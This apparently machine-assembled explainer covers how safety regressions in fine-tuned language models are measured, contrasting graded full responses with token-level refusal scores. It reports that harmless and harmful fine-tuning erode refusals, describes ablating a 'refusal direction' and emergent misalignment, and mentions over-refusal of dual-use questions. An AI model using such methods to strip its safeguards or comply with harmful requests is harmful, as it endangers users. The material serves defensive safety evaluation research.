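# Full-response and token-level evaluation of safety regressions in fine-tuned language models

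## What is a safety regression, and what does it mean to measure one?

A safety regression occurs when a language model is less safe after fine-tuning than it was before. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one job. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case. A company takes a chat model that its developer has already trained to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tunes it as an educational chatbot for high school students. The training examples contain nothing harmful. Before release, the company has to find out whether the chatbot still refuses dangerous requests.

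A developer can check for a safety regression by having the model write complete answers to a few hundred harmful requests and grading each answer. A quicker method is to measure the probability the model assigns to certain words, such as the opening of a refusal, without having it write anything. The two methods can lead to different decisions about the same model.

The company may not do the training itself. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) studies fine-tuning as a service, where a customer uploads data and a provider trains and hosts the resulting model. The provider controls the training procedure but not the data, and is still responsible for the model's output.

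### How a model writes, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a logit, a raw number, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(t)=\frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_{v}e^{z_v/T}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, the sum is over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces an end marker. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all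 the earlier tokens.

Suppose a model has a toy vocabulary of three tokens, and after a dangerous request its logits are 4 for "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), 2 for "Sure" and 1 for "Here". At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. If fine-tuning changes the first two logits to 3 and 3.5, "Sure" rises to 59% and "I" drops to 36%. Greedy decoding now begins with agreement instead of a refusal, although the two logits changed by only 1 and 1.5.

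Fine-tuning moves logits by changing the model's weights, the numbers inside the network from which it computes them. In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a prompt with the answer the trainer wants. Qi and colleagues write the aim as a search for the weight change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log p\left(a_i\mid s_i,u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), $u_i$ the user's message, $a_i$ the wanted answer and $\theta$ the original weights. Training therefore pushes up the probability of the wanted answers, token by token. When the data are harmless and contain no refusals, no term in this sum penalises the model for losing the habit of refusing.

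Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Many developers prefer the cheaper LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For a weight matrix $W$, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, write it, the model then uses

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. With $r=8$ and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536 numbers, against about 16.8 million in $W$. Across a whole model, according to Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, such methods typically train less than 1% of the parameters.

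### Refusal, and how harmless training weakens it

A refusal is a response that declines the request. Developers train models to refuse by showing them example refusals and by rewarding responses that people prefer. Models trained this way usually refuse most openly dangerous prompts.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can undo part of this. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. They then fine-tuned two models for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. The rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, a similar dataset, gave smaller increases in both models. Deliberate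 attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Unlike an attacker, though, the company with the school chatbot would have no reason to suspect its data.

Later work has confirmed the effect on newer models, and in one case the effect was much larger. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models on Alpaca examples. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts from Qi and colleagues, and used GPT-4o mini to grade the responses. The table gives the share of responses labelled unsafe.

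| Model | Training method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The jump after 100 examples is startling, but the training settings were aggressive, with five passes over the data and a learning rate (the size of each training step) two and a half times that of the 2023 Llama-2 experiments. In the same run, Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a company would probably notice. Qwen is more worrying because its unsafe share rose by 56 points while its MMLU score fell by less than five. LoRA protected both models at first, but Llama had lost most of that protection by 5,000 examples. The two methods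 also used different learning rates, so the table does not isolate the effect of freezing the weights.

The content of the data matters as well. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca or Dolly, and found a substantial increase in fulfilled unsafe requests for every combination of model and dataset. Most of the increase disappeared when they trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers instead of the human-written ones. Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly, a dataset that people regard as harmless, by estimated risk and trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples at a time. The model gave harmful responses to 71.3% of test prompts after training on the riskiest 1,000 examples, compared with 2.6% after training on the least risky 1,000.

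Sometimes a model is no less safe after fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and yes/no reading questions. Harmful responses generally became more common in the first two passes over the data and then less common again. By the last pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about where they had started, Qwen-3-4B was safer, and only Llama-3.2-1B was worse on average. It is not known whether this pattern holds for the largest current models, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own results. A company therefore has to measure whether fine-tuning on harmless data made its model less safe, because it cannot assume either answer.

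### The regression as a difference

The most common measure is the harmful-response rate, the share of complete responses that a grader labels harmful. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when nobody is attacking. Wang and colleagues define it as an average over a set of test prompts $D$:

$$\mathrm{HRR}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[h(x,y)\right]$$

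For each prompt $x$, the model with weights $\theta$ writes a response $y$, and $h(x,y)$ is 1 if the grader labels that response harmful and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value over all the responses the model might write, weighted by their probabilities. A prompt that the model would answer harmfully three times in ten contributes 0.3. Wang and colleagues use greedy decoding, which gives one response per prompt, so each prompt contributes 0 or 1. Their grader is Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content.

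Wang and colleagues also report a Safety Score, which has the same form but replaces the yes-or-no label with a number from a separate scoring model. This number can show that responses are becoming less safe before the grader labels any of them unsafe. During fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, the score fell from about 5 to below 1. This change needs careful interpretation because one appendix treats higher scores as safer, while another describes the same scoring model's output as a cost, where lower is safer.

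The regression is then a subtraction:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{HRR}(\theta_{\text{after}})-\mathrm{HRR}(\theta_{\text{before}})$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model became less safe. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on 100 examples, $\Delta$ is 69.2 percentage points with full fine-tuning and $-3.8$ points with LoRA, which means the model became safer after LoRA.

The subtraction only makes sense if everything except the weights stays the same, including the prompts. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate before any fine-tuning was 5.5% with the system prompt that goes with Alpaca, 4.5% with Dolly's, and 1.8% with the one that Qi and colleagues used for their harmful examples. They therefore kept the system prompt fixed within each comparison. If they had compared the Alpaca-trained model with the 1.8% baseline, the reported regression would have been 3.7 points larger with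 no change in the model.

$\Delta$ can also be small when the school's fine-tuned model is unsafe. For example, if the original and fine-tuned models each give harmful answers to a third of the prompts, the regression is zero.

### Complete responses or token probabilities

Full-generation evaluation follows the definition directly. The model writes a complete response to each test prompt, and a grader labels it. The grader sees what a user would see, but it can make mistakes. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the network has to run again for every token of every response and a grader then has to read the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested each checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, on 1,840 prompts. Four models, five datasets, four LoRA settings and five passes make 400 checkpoints, or about 736,000 responses to generate and grade. Fraser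 and colleagues note that because evaluation takes so much computation, researchers usually run an experiment once, with fixed settings, and so cannot tell how much of a difference is due to chance.

A token-level score is computed without generating a response. The evaluator runs the model once on the prompt and reads the probabilities or logits of chosen tokens at the point where the response would begin. *GradShield* (2026) subtracts the logit of "Sure" from the logit of "I" and reports that this difference drops as the harmful-response rate starts to climb. Other scores add up the probabilities of refusal openings. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), this total fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07 across five models after fine-tuning on harmful data, a much harsher treatment than Alpaca. A related method compares the probabilities of two prewritten answers,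 one safe and one unsafe. These methods need no grader and take little enough compute to repeat many times during training. However, they require access to the model's logits, which a company fine-tuning through someone else's service may not have. The evaluator must also choose the tokens or answers in advance, so the score doesn't show what the model would have gone on to write.

### Refusal, compliance and harm

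This literature uses "safety" for three different quantities. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The compliance rate is the share of unsafe requests that it fulfils. Fraser and colleagues count a response as compliant if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the request. The harmful-response rate measures how often the content itself is harmful. A token-level score based on refusal openings is closest to the refusal rate, but a company worried about its students presumably cares most about harm.

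Refusal rate and harmfulness are separate quantities, because a lost refusal does not always produce a harmful answer. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly, it fulfilled more unsafe requests, but the average toxicity of responses that fulfilled hate-speech requests changed little. Some of these responses did what the user asked but were essentially harmless. In Mistral-7B, toxicity did rise, and a few responses were extreme. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports refusal and content safety side by side, because a model may refuse less often and still write less harmful content when it does answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied a compliance grader and a harm grader to the same Alpaca-trained checkpoints, and the graders' results did not match.

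A single response can also mix refusal and compliance, as when a model opens with a warning, declines, and then supplies part of what the user wanted. For that reason, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats refusal as an intermediate signal and separately scores how far a response legitimises the harmful aim and how far it enables it. A clear refusal gets zero on both. Some responses are neither refusals nor harmful compliance. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) puts repetitive and unclear answers in this group but keeps them in the total, so the refusal and harmful compliance rates need not add up to 100%. If fine-tuning leaves a model repeating itself, its refusal rate can fall sharply with no increase in harmful answers.

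## What do token-level safety scores compute?

Token-level scores differ in how much text they cover. The narrowest compare the logits of two possible first words, while the widest cover a whole prewritten answer or a response as the model generates it.

Researchers want such scores partly because they take little compute. A first-token score requires one run of the network, while a 300-token response requires about 300. The scores are also continuous. Under greedy decoding, a model keeps opening with "I" as long as "I" has the highest logit, so the harmful-response rate can stay at zero while the logit lead of "I" over "Sure" shrinks from 6 to 0.5. A score based on the logits changes throughout that decline.

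Token-level scores are also differentiable, and the derivative shows how a tiny change in any weight affects the score. The harmful-response rate has no such derivative because picking the top token and labelling a response are all-or-nothing steps.

### The gap between two first-token logits

*GradShield* uses the simplest score, the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the response to prompt $x$:

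$$S(x)=z_{\text{I}}(x)-z_{\text{Sure}}(x)$$

At temperature 1 the softmax divides both tokens by the same sum, which cancels in their ratio:

$$\frac{p(\text{I})}{p(\text{Sure})}=e^{S(x)}$$

Suppose a model's logits are 12.0 for "I" and 10.0 for "Sure". The gap is 2, so "I" is about 7.4 times as probable as "Sure". If fine-tuning changes the logits to 10.5 and 11.0, the gap becomes −0.5 and "I" is about 0.6 times as probable as "Sure".

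*GradShield* needs a differentiable score because its purpose is to screen training data. A training step on one example changes the weights by $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the update computed from that example. For a small step, the gap on a harmful prompt changes by approximately

$$\Delta S\approx-\eta\; g\cdot\nabla_\theta S$$

where $\nabla_\theta S$ lists the derivative of the gap with respect to each weight. If the product $g\cdot\nabla_\theta S$ is positive, training on the example lowers the gap. The method computes this product for every training example, using the original model and a single harmful prompt, and removes the examples with the highest values. The choice of prompt made little difference, since values from one prompt correlated at 0.92 with the average from nine others.

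The choice of "I" and "Sure" came from observing models during harmful fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most probable first token on every harmful prompt for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on about 85% of them for Qwen2.5-7B. "Sure" became the most probable first token on almost all of the prompts within 10 to 15 training steps for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and within 20 to 25 for Llama-2-7B.

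The gap depends only on the logits of "I" and "Sure". Suppose fine-tuning leaves "I" at 12.0 and "Sure" at 10.0 but raises "Here", as in "Here are the steps", to 14.0. The gap is still 2, but if these three tokens hold nearly all the probability, the model now opens with "Here" 87% of the time and with "I" only 12% of the time.

A harmful answer can also begin with "I", so in one test all the harmful training examples were rewritten to begin "I can help with this." Fine-tuning on them still raised the logit of "Sure" significantly, and the filter still worked. Without the filter, all of the fine-tuned model's responses lacked a refusal keyword, compared with 7% with the filter and 4% before fine-tuning. This is good evidence for the filter, which takes its gradients from the original model, but weaker evidence for measuring the gap on the fine-tuned model, which has just learned to start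 harmful answers with "I".

For its final results, *GradShield* graded complete responses to 100 harmful questions, using a list of refusal keywords and a harmfulness score from GPT-4.1. In its main experiment, it fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. Filtering this data cut the share of responses without a refusal keyword from 98% to 1%.

### The log-odds of a refusal token

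A broader score weighs refusal openings against the whole vocabulary. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, chose a small set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens that usually begin a model's refusals and added up their probabilities:

$$P_{\text{refusal}}=\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}}p_t,\qquad \text{refusal metric}=\log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1-P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

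The metric is the log-odds of $P_{\text{refusal}}$. It is zero when refusal tokens and all other tokens have equal total probability, and it spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, a probability of 0.99 becomes 4.6, and 0.999 becomes 6.9.

In the example with "Here", $P_{\text{refusal}}$ is about 0.12 and the metric is −2.0, but the gap between "I" and "Sure" is +2. The two scores have opposite signs even though they use the same logits.

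For the Gemma, Yi, Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models, the set $\mathcal{R}$ contains only one token, the one that begins "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Qwen has a second, which begins "As an AI". Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) checked this choice on Llama-3 8B Instruct in *SDialog*, a paper on a software toolkit for dialogue systems. On harmful requests, "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first token. On harmless requests, the most probable first token was "Here", with an average of 0.26. So one token separates harmful from harmless requests well in this model, at least before fine-tuning.

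After fine-tuning, the set of refusal tokens may no longer match how the model begins its refusals. If a model trained on customer-service chats learns to begin them with "Unfortunately", which is not in the set, $P_{\text{refusal}}$ falls even though the model refuses as often as before. Evaluators should therefore read some of a fine-tuned model's refusals before using this metric on it.

Arditi and colleagues used the metric to filter prompts and then to search for a "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activations that controls whether it refuses. They dropped harmful prompts that scored below zero, since the model would probably not refuse them, and harmless prompts that scored above zero. Each candidate direction was the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, at one layer of the network and one position in the text between the user's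 message and the response.

The search went as follows for each candidate:

1. Remove the direction from the model's activations and average the refusal metric over 32 harmful prompts. A low value means that the model has stopped favouring refusal openings.
2. Add the direction and average the metric over 32 harmless prompts. The value has to be above zero, meaning that the model now favours refusing even these.
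3. Check that removing the direction barely changes the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts.

The selected candidate was the one with the lowest value in step 1 among those that passed. A model with 32 layers and five positions has 160 candidates, so using complete responses in steps 1 and 2 would require generating and grading 10,240 responses.

The search also excluded the last fifth of the layers because directions near the output can correspond to particular words. Removing one of those could give an excellent token-level score simply by stopping the model from producing "I", without changing anything more general about refusal.

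Arditi and colleagues based their results on generated responses rather than on the metric. In their appendix, they call the metric an efficient proxy and say that the most accurate way to tell whether a model refuses is to generate a full response and judge it. To test the chosen directions on 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they generated responses of up to 512 tokens with greedy decoding. They checked each response for refusal with a keyword list and for harmful content with Llama Guard 2, the predecessor of Llama Guard 3.

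### The probability of a refusal phrase

"I" is ambiguous, but "I can't help" is much less so. To score a phrase, the evaluator appends it to the prompt and runs the network once over the combined text. The network makes a prediction at every position, so this run gives the probability of each token in the phrase given the tokens before it. As with a complete response, the probability of the phrase $y$ is their product:

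$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the phrase and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A three-token phrase with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of −1.02.

A model can refuse in many ways, so Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, added up the probabilities of a list of standard refusals $y_1,\dots,y_n$:

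$$P_{\text{refusal}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid x)$$

Short phrases tend to add more to this total, because each extra token multiplies a phrase's probability by a number below one. The total can also count the same response twice. If the list contains both "I'm sorry" and "I'm sorry, but I can't", a response that begins with the longer phrase counts towards both.

To remove the effect of length, Oppong and colleagues divided each log-probability by the number of tokens and kept the highest result:

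$$\mathrm{SLL}(x)=\max_i\frac{\log P(y_i\mid x)}{|y_i|}$$

The length-normalised score for the three-token phrase is −0.34 per token. A six-token phrase with the same score would have a probability of only 0.13. The score therefore makes phrases of different lengths comparable, but it no longer gives the chance that the model will refuse.

The difference appears in their data. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmful prompts in four African languages. They did not fine-tune the models themselves. They used refusal phrases because they considered language-model graders unreliable in these languages. The table shows the averages for literally translated prompts.

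| Language | Best phrase, log-probability per token | All phrases, summed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −1.280 | 0.18% |
| Hausa | −1.563 | 3.57% |
| Swahili | −1.742 | 0.22% |
| Twi | −2.512 | 0.23% |

Amharic has the highest score per token and the lowest summed probability, probably because the models' tokenizers break Amharic words into many small pieces. The later pieces of a word are easy to predict, which raises the average per token, but having more pieces lowers the product of their probabilities. Ranking these languages by refusal would therefore give a different order for each column.

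Both forms also depend on the list covering the ways the model refuses. Oppong and colleagues note that their phrases miss refusals in an unexpected language. Qwen2.5, for instance, replied to one Twi prompt with an apology in French that it was not sure it had understood the question. They add that a low score may partly reflect poor writing, since the models often repeated themselves or produced corrupted text in these languages.

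### The probability of an answer letter

An evaluator can also turn the safety test into a multiple-choice question. The prompt contains a request and two possible replies, labelled A and B, and asks which one is better. The evaluator reads the logits of the letters at the point where the model would answer. With $u$ as the letter of the unsafe reply and the sum running over the letters on offer, the score is

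$$P_{\text{unsafe}}=\frac{e^{z_u}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the safe reply's letter has a logit of 3.0 and the unsafe reply's letter has 2.0, the score is 27%.

Part of this number may come from a model's bias towards one letter, regardless of which reply it labels. Suppose the content of the replies contributes $d$ to the gap between the unsafe and safe letters, and a bias towards "A" contributes $b$. The gap is $d+b$ when the unsafe reply is A and $d-b$ when it is B. If the two effects add, averaging the gaps from both orders gives $d$.

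Restricting the sum to the letters can also hide how unlikely the letters are. If the model would normally begin with "I" or "Neither", the letters together may have only 2% of the probability, and the score then compares two tokens that the model would almost never write. Even a model that does answer with a letter is choosing between replies that someone else wrote, so the score is useful as a safety measure only if those choices correlate with what the model writes when a user makes the request directly.

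### The preference between two prewritten answers

Fixed-answer preference keeps the two prewritten replies but drops the letters, and measures how probable each reply is as a continuation of the prompt. It is common in research on emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow task. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) first computes the average log-probability per token of an answer $y$ under a model $M$:

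$$q_M(y\mid x)=\frac{\log P_M(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

The preference for the misaligned answer $y^m$ over the aligned answer $y^a$, and its change from the base model $B$, are then

$$S_M=q_M(y^m\mid x)-q_M(y^a\mid x),\qquad \Delta S_M=S_M-S_B$$

A positive $\Delta S_M$ means that fine-tuning moved the model towards the misaligned answer, but the model may still favour the aligned one. Suppose the misaligned answer's average log-probability per token rises from −2.0 to −1.6 after fine-tuning, and the aligned answer's falls from −1.2 to −1.3. $S$ rises from −0.8 to −0.3, so $\Delta S_M$ is 0.5. But if both answers are 100 tokens long, the remaining difference of 0.3 per token still makes the aligned one $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, times as probable.

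$\Delta S_M$ can also rise because the aligned answer became less probable, for instance when fine-tuning changes the model's writing style. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a margin equal to the average total log-probability of a set of misaligned answers minus the average for a set of aligned answers. The margin is not divided by length because the answers in each pair have matching lengths. To address the problem, the paper also computes the two averages separately. Where these are available, it reports the misaligned average directly and keeps the aligned one for reference, since the aligned average can change for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

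That paper uses the margin as its main measure for three reasons. Its language-model grader gave only about ten different alignment scores, so a misalignment rate based on a cutoff of 30 points mostly counted how often the grader gave one particular score. The graded rates also failed to separate models fine-tuned on insecure code from models fine-tuned on educational code. Finally, the margin is differentiable. The first two reasons are specific to that grader and experiment, and a better grader might resolve them, but differentiability would still be a reason to use the margin.

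These scores are useful only if the prewritten answers resemble what the model would write. A model could give a huge number of different long answers, and it can become more dangerous in ways that neither prewritten answer resembles. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* states that its preference score does not directly estimate how often a model generates misaligned responses. It therefore also samples responses of up to 600 tokens, and counts a response as misaligned if a grader scores its alignment below 30 and its coherence at 70 or more.

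### A margin followed through the response

The scores so far use either the start of the response or text that the model did not write. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, let the model write and compute a score at every step. They made a list of 21 compliant words and phrases, such as "Sure", "Step 1" and "You can", and another of 26 that suggest refusal, such as "I can't", "Sorry" and "illegal". At step $t$ they average the ten highest logits among the tokens from each list and subtract:

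$$S_t=\mu_{\text{cmp}}(t)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

The sign is the reverse of GradShield's, so a positive margin favours compliance. $S_0$ is the margin before the model has written anything. Two other summaries are the average margin over the response and the crossing time, the first step at which the margin drops below zero. If the margins at four steps are 1.2, 0.4, −0.8 and −1.5, the crossing time is 3 and the average is about −0.18. A score taken only at the first step would be 1.2, which favours compliance.

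The margin relies on the listed words meaning the same thing throughout a response, a stronger assumption than the first-token scores require. "Illegal" may appear in a refusal, but also halfway through instructions for selling illegal goods. The method also splits phrases into single tokens and ignores their order, so "Do the following" puts "the" on the compliant list, although "the" is a likely next word in almost any English sentence. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the lists pick up common tokens this way and describe it as a deliberate simplification. They report that their conclusions held when they altered the lists.

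Raw margins are not comparable between models. On harmful prompts under the same multi-turn attack, $S_0$ averaged 1.45 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 11.97 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model's margins are therefore rescaled against its own margins on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts in the same format. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning avoids most of this problem because the vocabulary and word lists stay the same, but fine-tuning could still change the overall scale of the logits.

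Tracking the margin across a response loses much of the saving in computation because the model has to generate the response, though it still doesn't require a grader. It also needs the logits or log-probabilities of all the listed tokens at each step, so a service that returns only the few most probable tokens does not provide enough information.

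## Why can a token-level score and the full response disagree?

A first-token score measures how a response is likely to begin, while a grader judges the whole response. Elementary probability connects the two. For a prompt $x$, the probability of a harmful response is a sum over all the ways the response could open:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,o)$$

Here $o$ is an opening, such as the first token or the first few words. Each opening contributes its own probability multiplied by the probability that a response with that opening turns out to be harmful. The identity holds for any model and any grader, as long as every response has exactly one opening. Sorting the openings into refusals and everything else leaves three numbers:

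$$P(\text{harm})=r\,a+(1-r)\,b$$

Let $r$ be the probability that a response opens with a refusal, $a$ the probability of harm after a refusal opening, and $b$ the probability of harm after any other opening. A refusal-token score measures $r$, or a quantity that changes with it. The score contains no information about $a$ or $b$, and fine-tuning can change all three.

The following invented cases start from the same model, which opens with a refusal 90% of the time on some harmful request.

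| | Refusal opening, $r$ | Harm after it, $a$ | Harm after other openings, $b$ | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.059 |
| Case A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.230 |
| Case B | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.034 |

In case A, the model opens with a refusal as often as before, but a fifth of the responses that open this way now go on to be harmful. Total harm almost quadruples while the refusal-token score stays the same. In case B, the model opens with a refusal less than half as often, but harm falls because the responses that no longer open with a refusal are nearly always safe. An evaluator relying on the score would report a serious regression.

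Writing $r'$, $a'$ and $b'$ for the values after fine-tuning, the regression splits into three terms:

$$\Delta=(r'-r)(a-b)+r'(a'-a)+(1-r')(b'-b)$$

The first term is the regression that the change in openings would have caused on its own. In case B it is +0.245, and the third term, −0.270, more than cancels it. In case A the first term is zero, and the whole regression of 0.171 comes from the second term. A refusal-token score can approximate only the first term, so it works when $a$ and $b$ stay roughly constant. Because of the weights, if a fine-tuned model still opens with a refusal nearly every time, even a small rise in $a$ adds a lot of harm, whereas $b$ hardly matters.

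When results are averaged over a test set, the same drop in $r$ can accompany different changes in harm, depending on which requests the model stops refusing. Suppose a model always refuses two requests. If it stopped refusing, it would answer the first harmfully 90% of the time, but it has no dangerous knowledge about the second. Losing either refusal lowers the average $r$ from 1 to 0.5, but average harm rises to 45% if the model stops refusing the first request and stays at zero if it stops refusing the second.

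### Refusals in unexpected words

An evaluator can also get $r$ itself wrong. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, collected 8,512 refusals that seven open-weight models, from Gemma-4-E2B to Qwen3.8-27B, wrote under greedy decoding. A panel of three safety classifiers decided which responses were refusals. A list of refusal openings, extended separately for each model, missed 715 of the refusals (about 8%). Of those missed, 37% began with a deflection such as "I'm here to provide factual information", 26% objected that the request was illegal, harmful or based on a false premise, and 25% were explicit refusals with wording not on the list, such as "No, I cannot".

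The miss rate ranged from 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B to 20% for Qwen2.5-7B. A constant miss rate would barely distort a before-and-after comparison, but one that rises during fine-tuning would distort it more. If a model refuses 90% of requests both before and after fine-tuning, but its list misses 2.5% of the refusals before and 20% after, the measured refusal rate drops from 88% to 72%.

A list of refusal openings can also count too many refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared such a list with the labels of two judge models on 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the refusal rate was 32.8% by the list and 20.9% by the judges, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, it was 7.0% by the list and 11.5% by the judges, because the model declined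 in a more conversational way. On a harmful request, a refusal phrase followed by compliance raises $a$ and can produce case A.

Some refusals contain nothing that a list of refusal markers could match. The taxonomy in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) has a category for implicit non-compliance, which includes responses with no refusal marker. The reader has to infer from the content that the model won't do what the user asked.

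### What "I" leaves open

Many token-level scores treat "I" as a refusal, although the response may not commit to refusing until several tokens later. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". The word that commits the response to refusing starts at the seventh token. In the examples they examined, this token was "cannot", "don" (from "don't") or "can" (from "can't"), and "can" alone could still lead to an offer of help.

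This ambiguity is enough to produce case A. Suppose the response turns out harmful 1% of the time after "I can't" and 50% of the time after "I can help", and that before fine-tuning the model always continues "I" with "can't". If fine-tuning makes it continue with "can help" in 39% of cases, the probability of harm after "I" rises from 1% to about 20%, even though the probability of "I" has not changed.

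An opening of several words can still be ambiguous. Howard and colleagues could not put "I can help" on their list of refusal openings because it also begins ordinary answers. But 31 of the 8,512 refusals began that way, as in "I can help you with creative writing, but I cannot generate fake reviews". Nearly all 31 came from two small Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. In 29 of them, the model declined before giving any of the requested content, so a grader reading the full response would have had little trouble recognizing the refusal.

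### Safe answers that are not refusals

OpenAI has trained models with a method that could produce case B, in which the model becomes safer while refusing less. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that a choice between answering fully and refusing works badly for dual-use requests, where the same information has both legitimate and harmful uses. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks when the wording was neutral but refused when the wording sounded more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

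Their alternative, safe-completion training, rewards the content of the answer. One model scores how safe the response is, from 0 to 1, another scores how helpful it is, and the reward is the product:

$$\text{reward}=\text{helpfulness}\times\text{safety}$$

Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a general overview without dangerous detail scores 1 and 0.6. The overall reward is then 0.1 for the refusal and 0.6 for the overview. A fully dangerous answer gets 0, however helpful it is. The model therefore learns to give a safe partial answer where one exists. In an earlier training stage, it learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

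Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one with safe-completion training and one with refusal training, and kept everything else the same. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was more helpful, safer on dual-use prompts, and about equally safe on malicious ones. In a separate test, human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful on 53% of prompts and the refusal-trained version more helpful on 30%. GPT-5 Thinking also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

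OpenAI ran these tests on its own models and did not include token-level scores, so the effect on $r$ is an inference. Training of this kind should reduce refusal openings on borderline requests without increasing harm, but some responses will still open with a refusal. For example, GPT-5's published answer to the fireworks question opens with "Sorry" and declines to give the specifications before offering general guidance, so a refusal-token score could classify it correctly.

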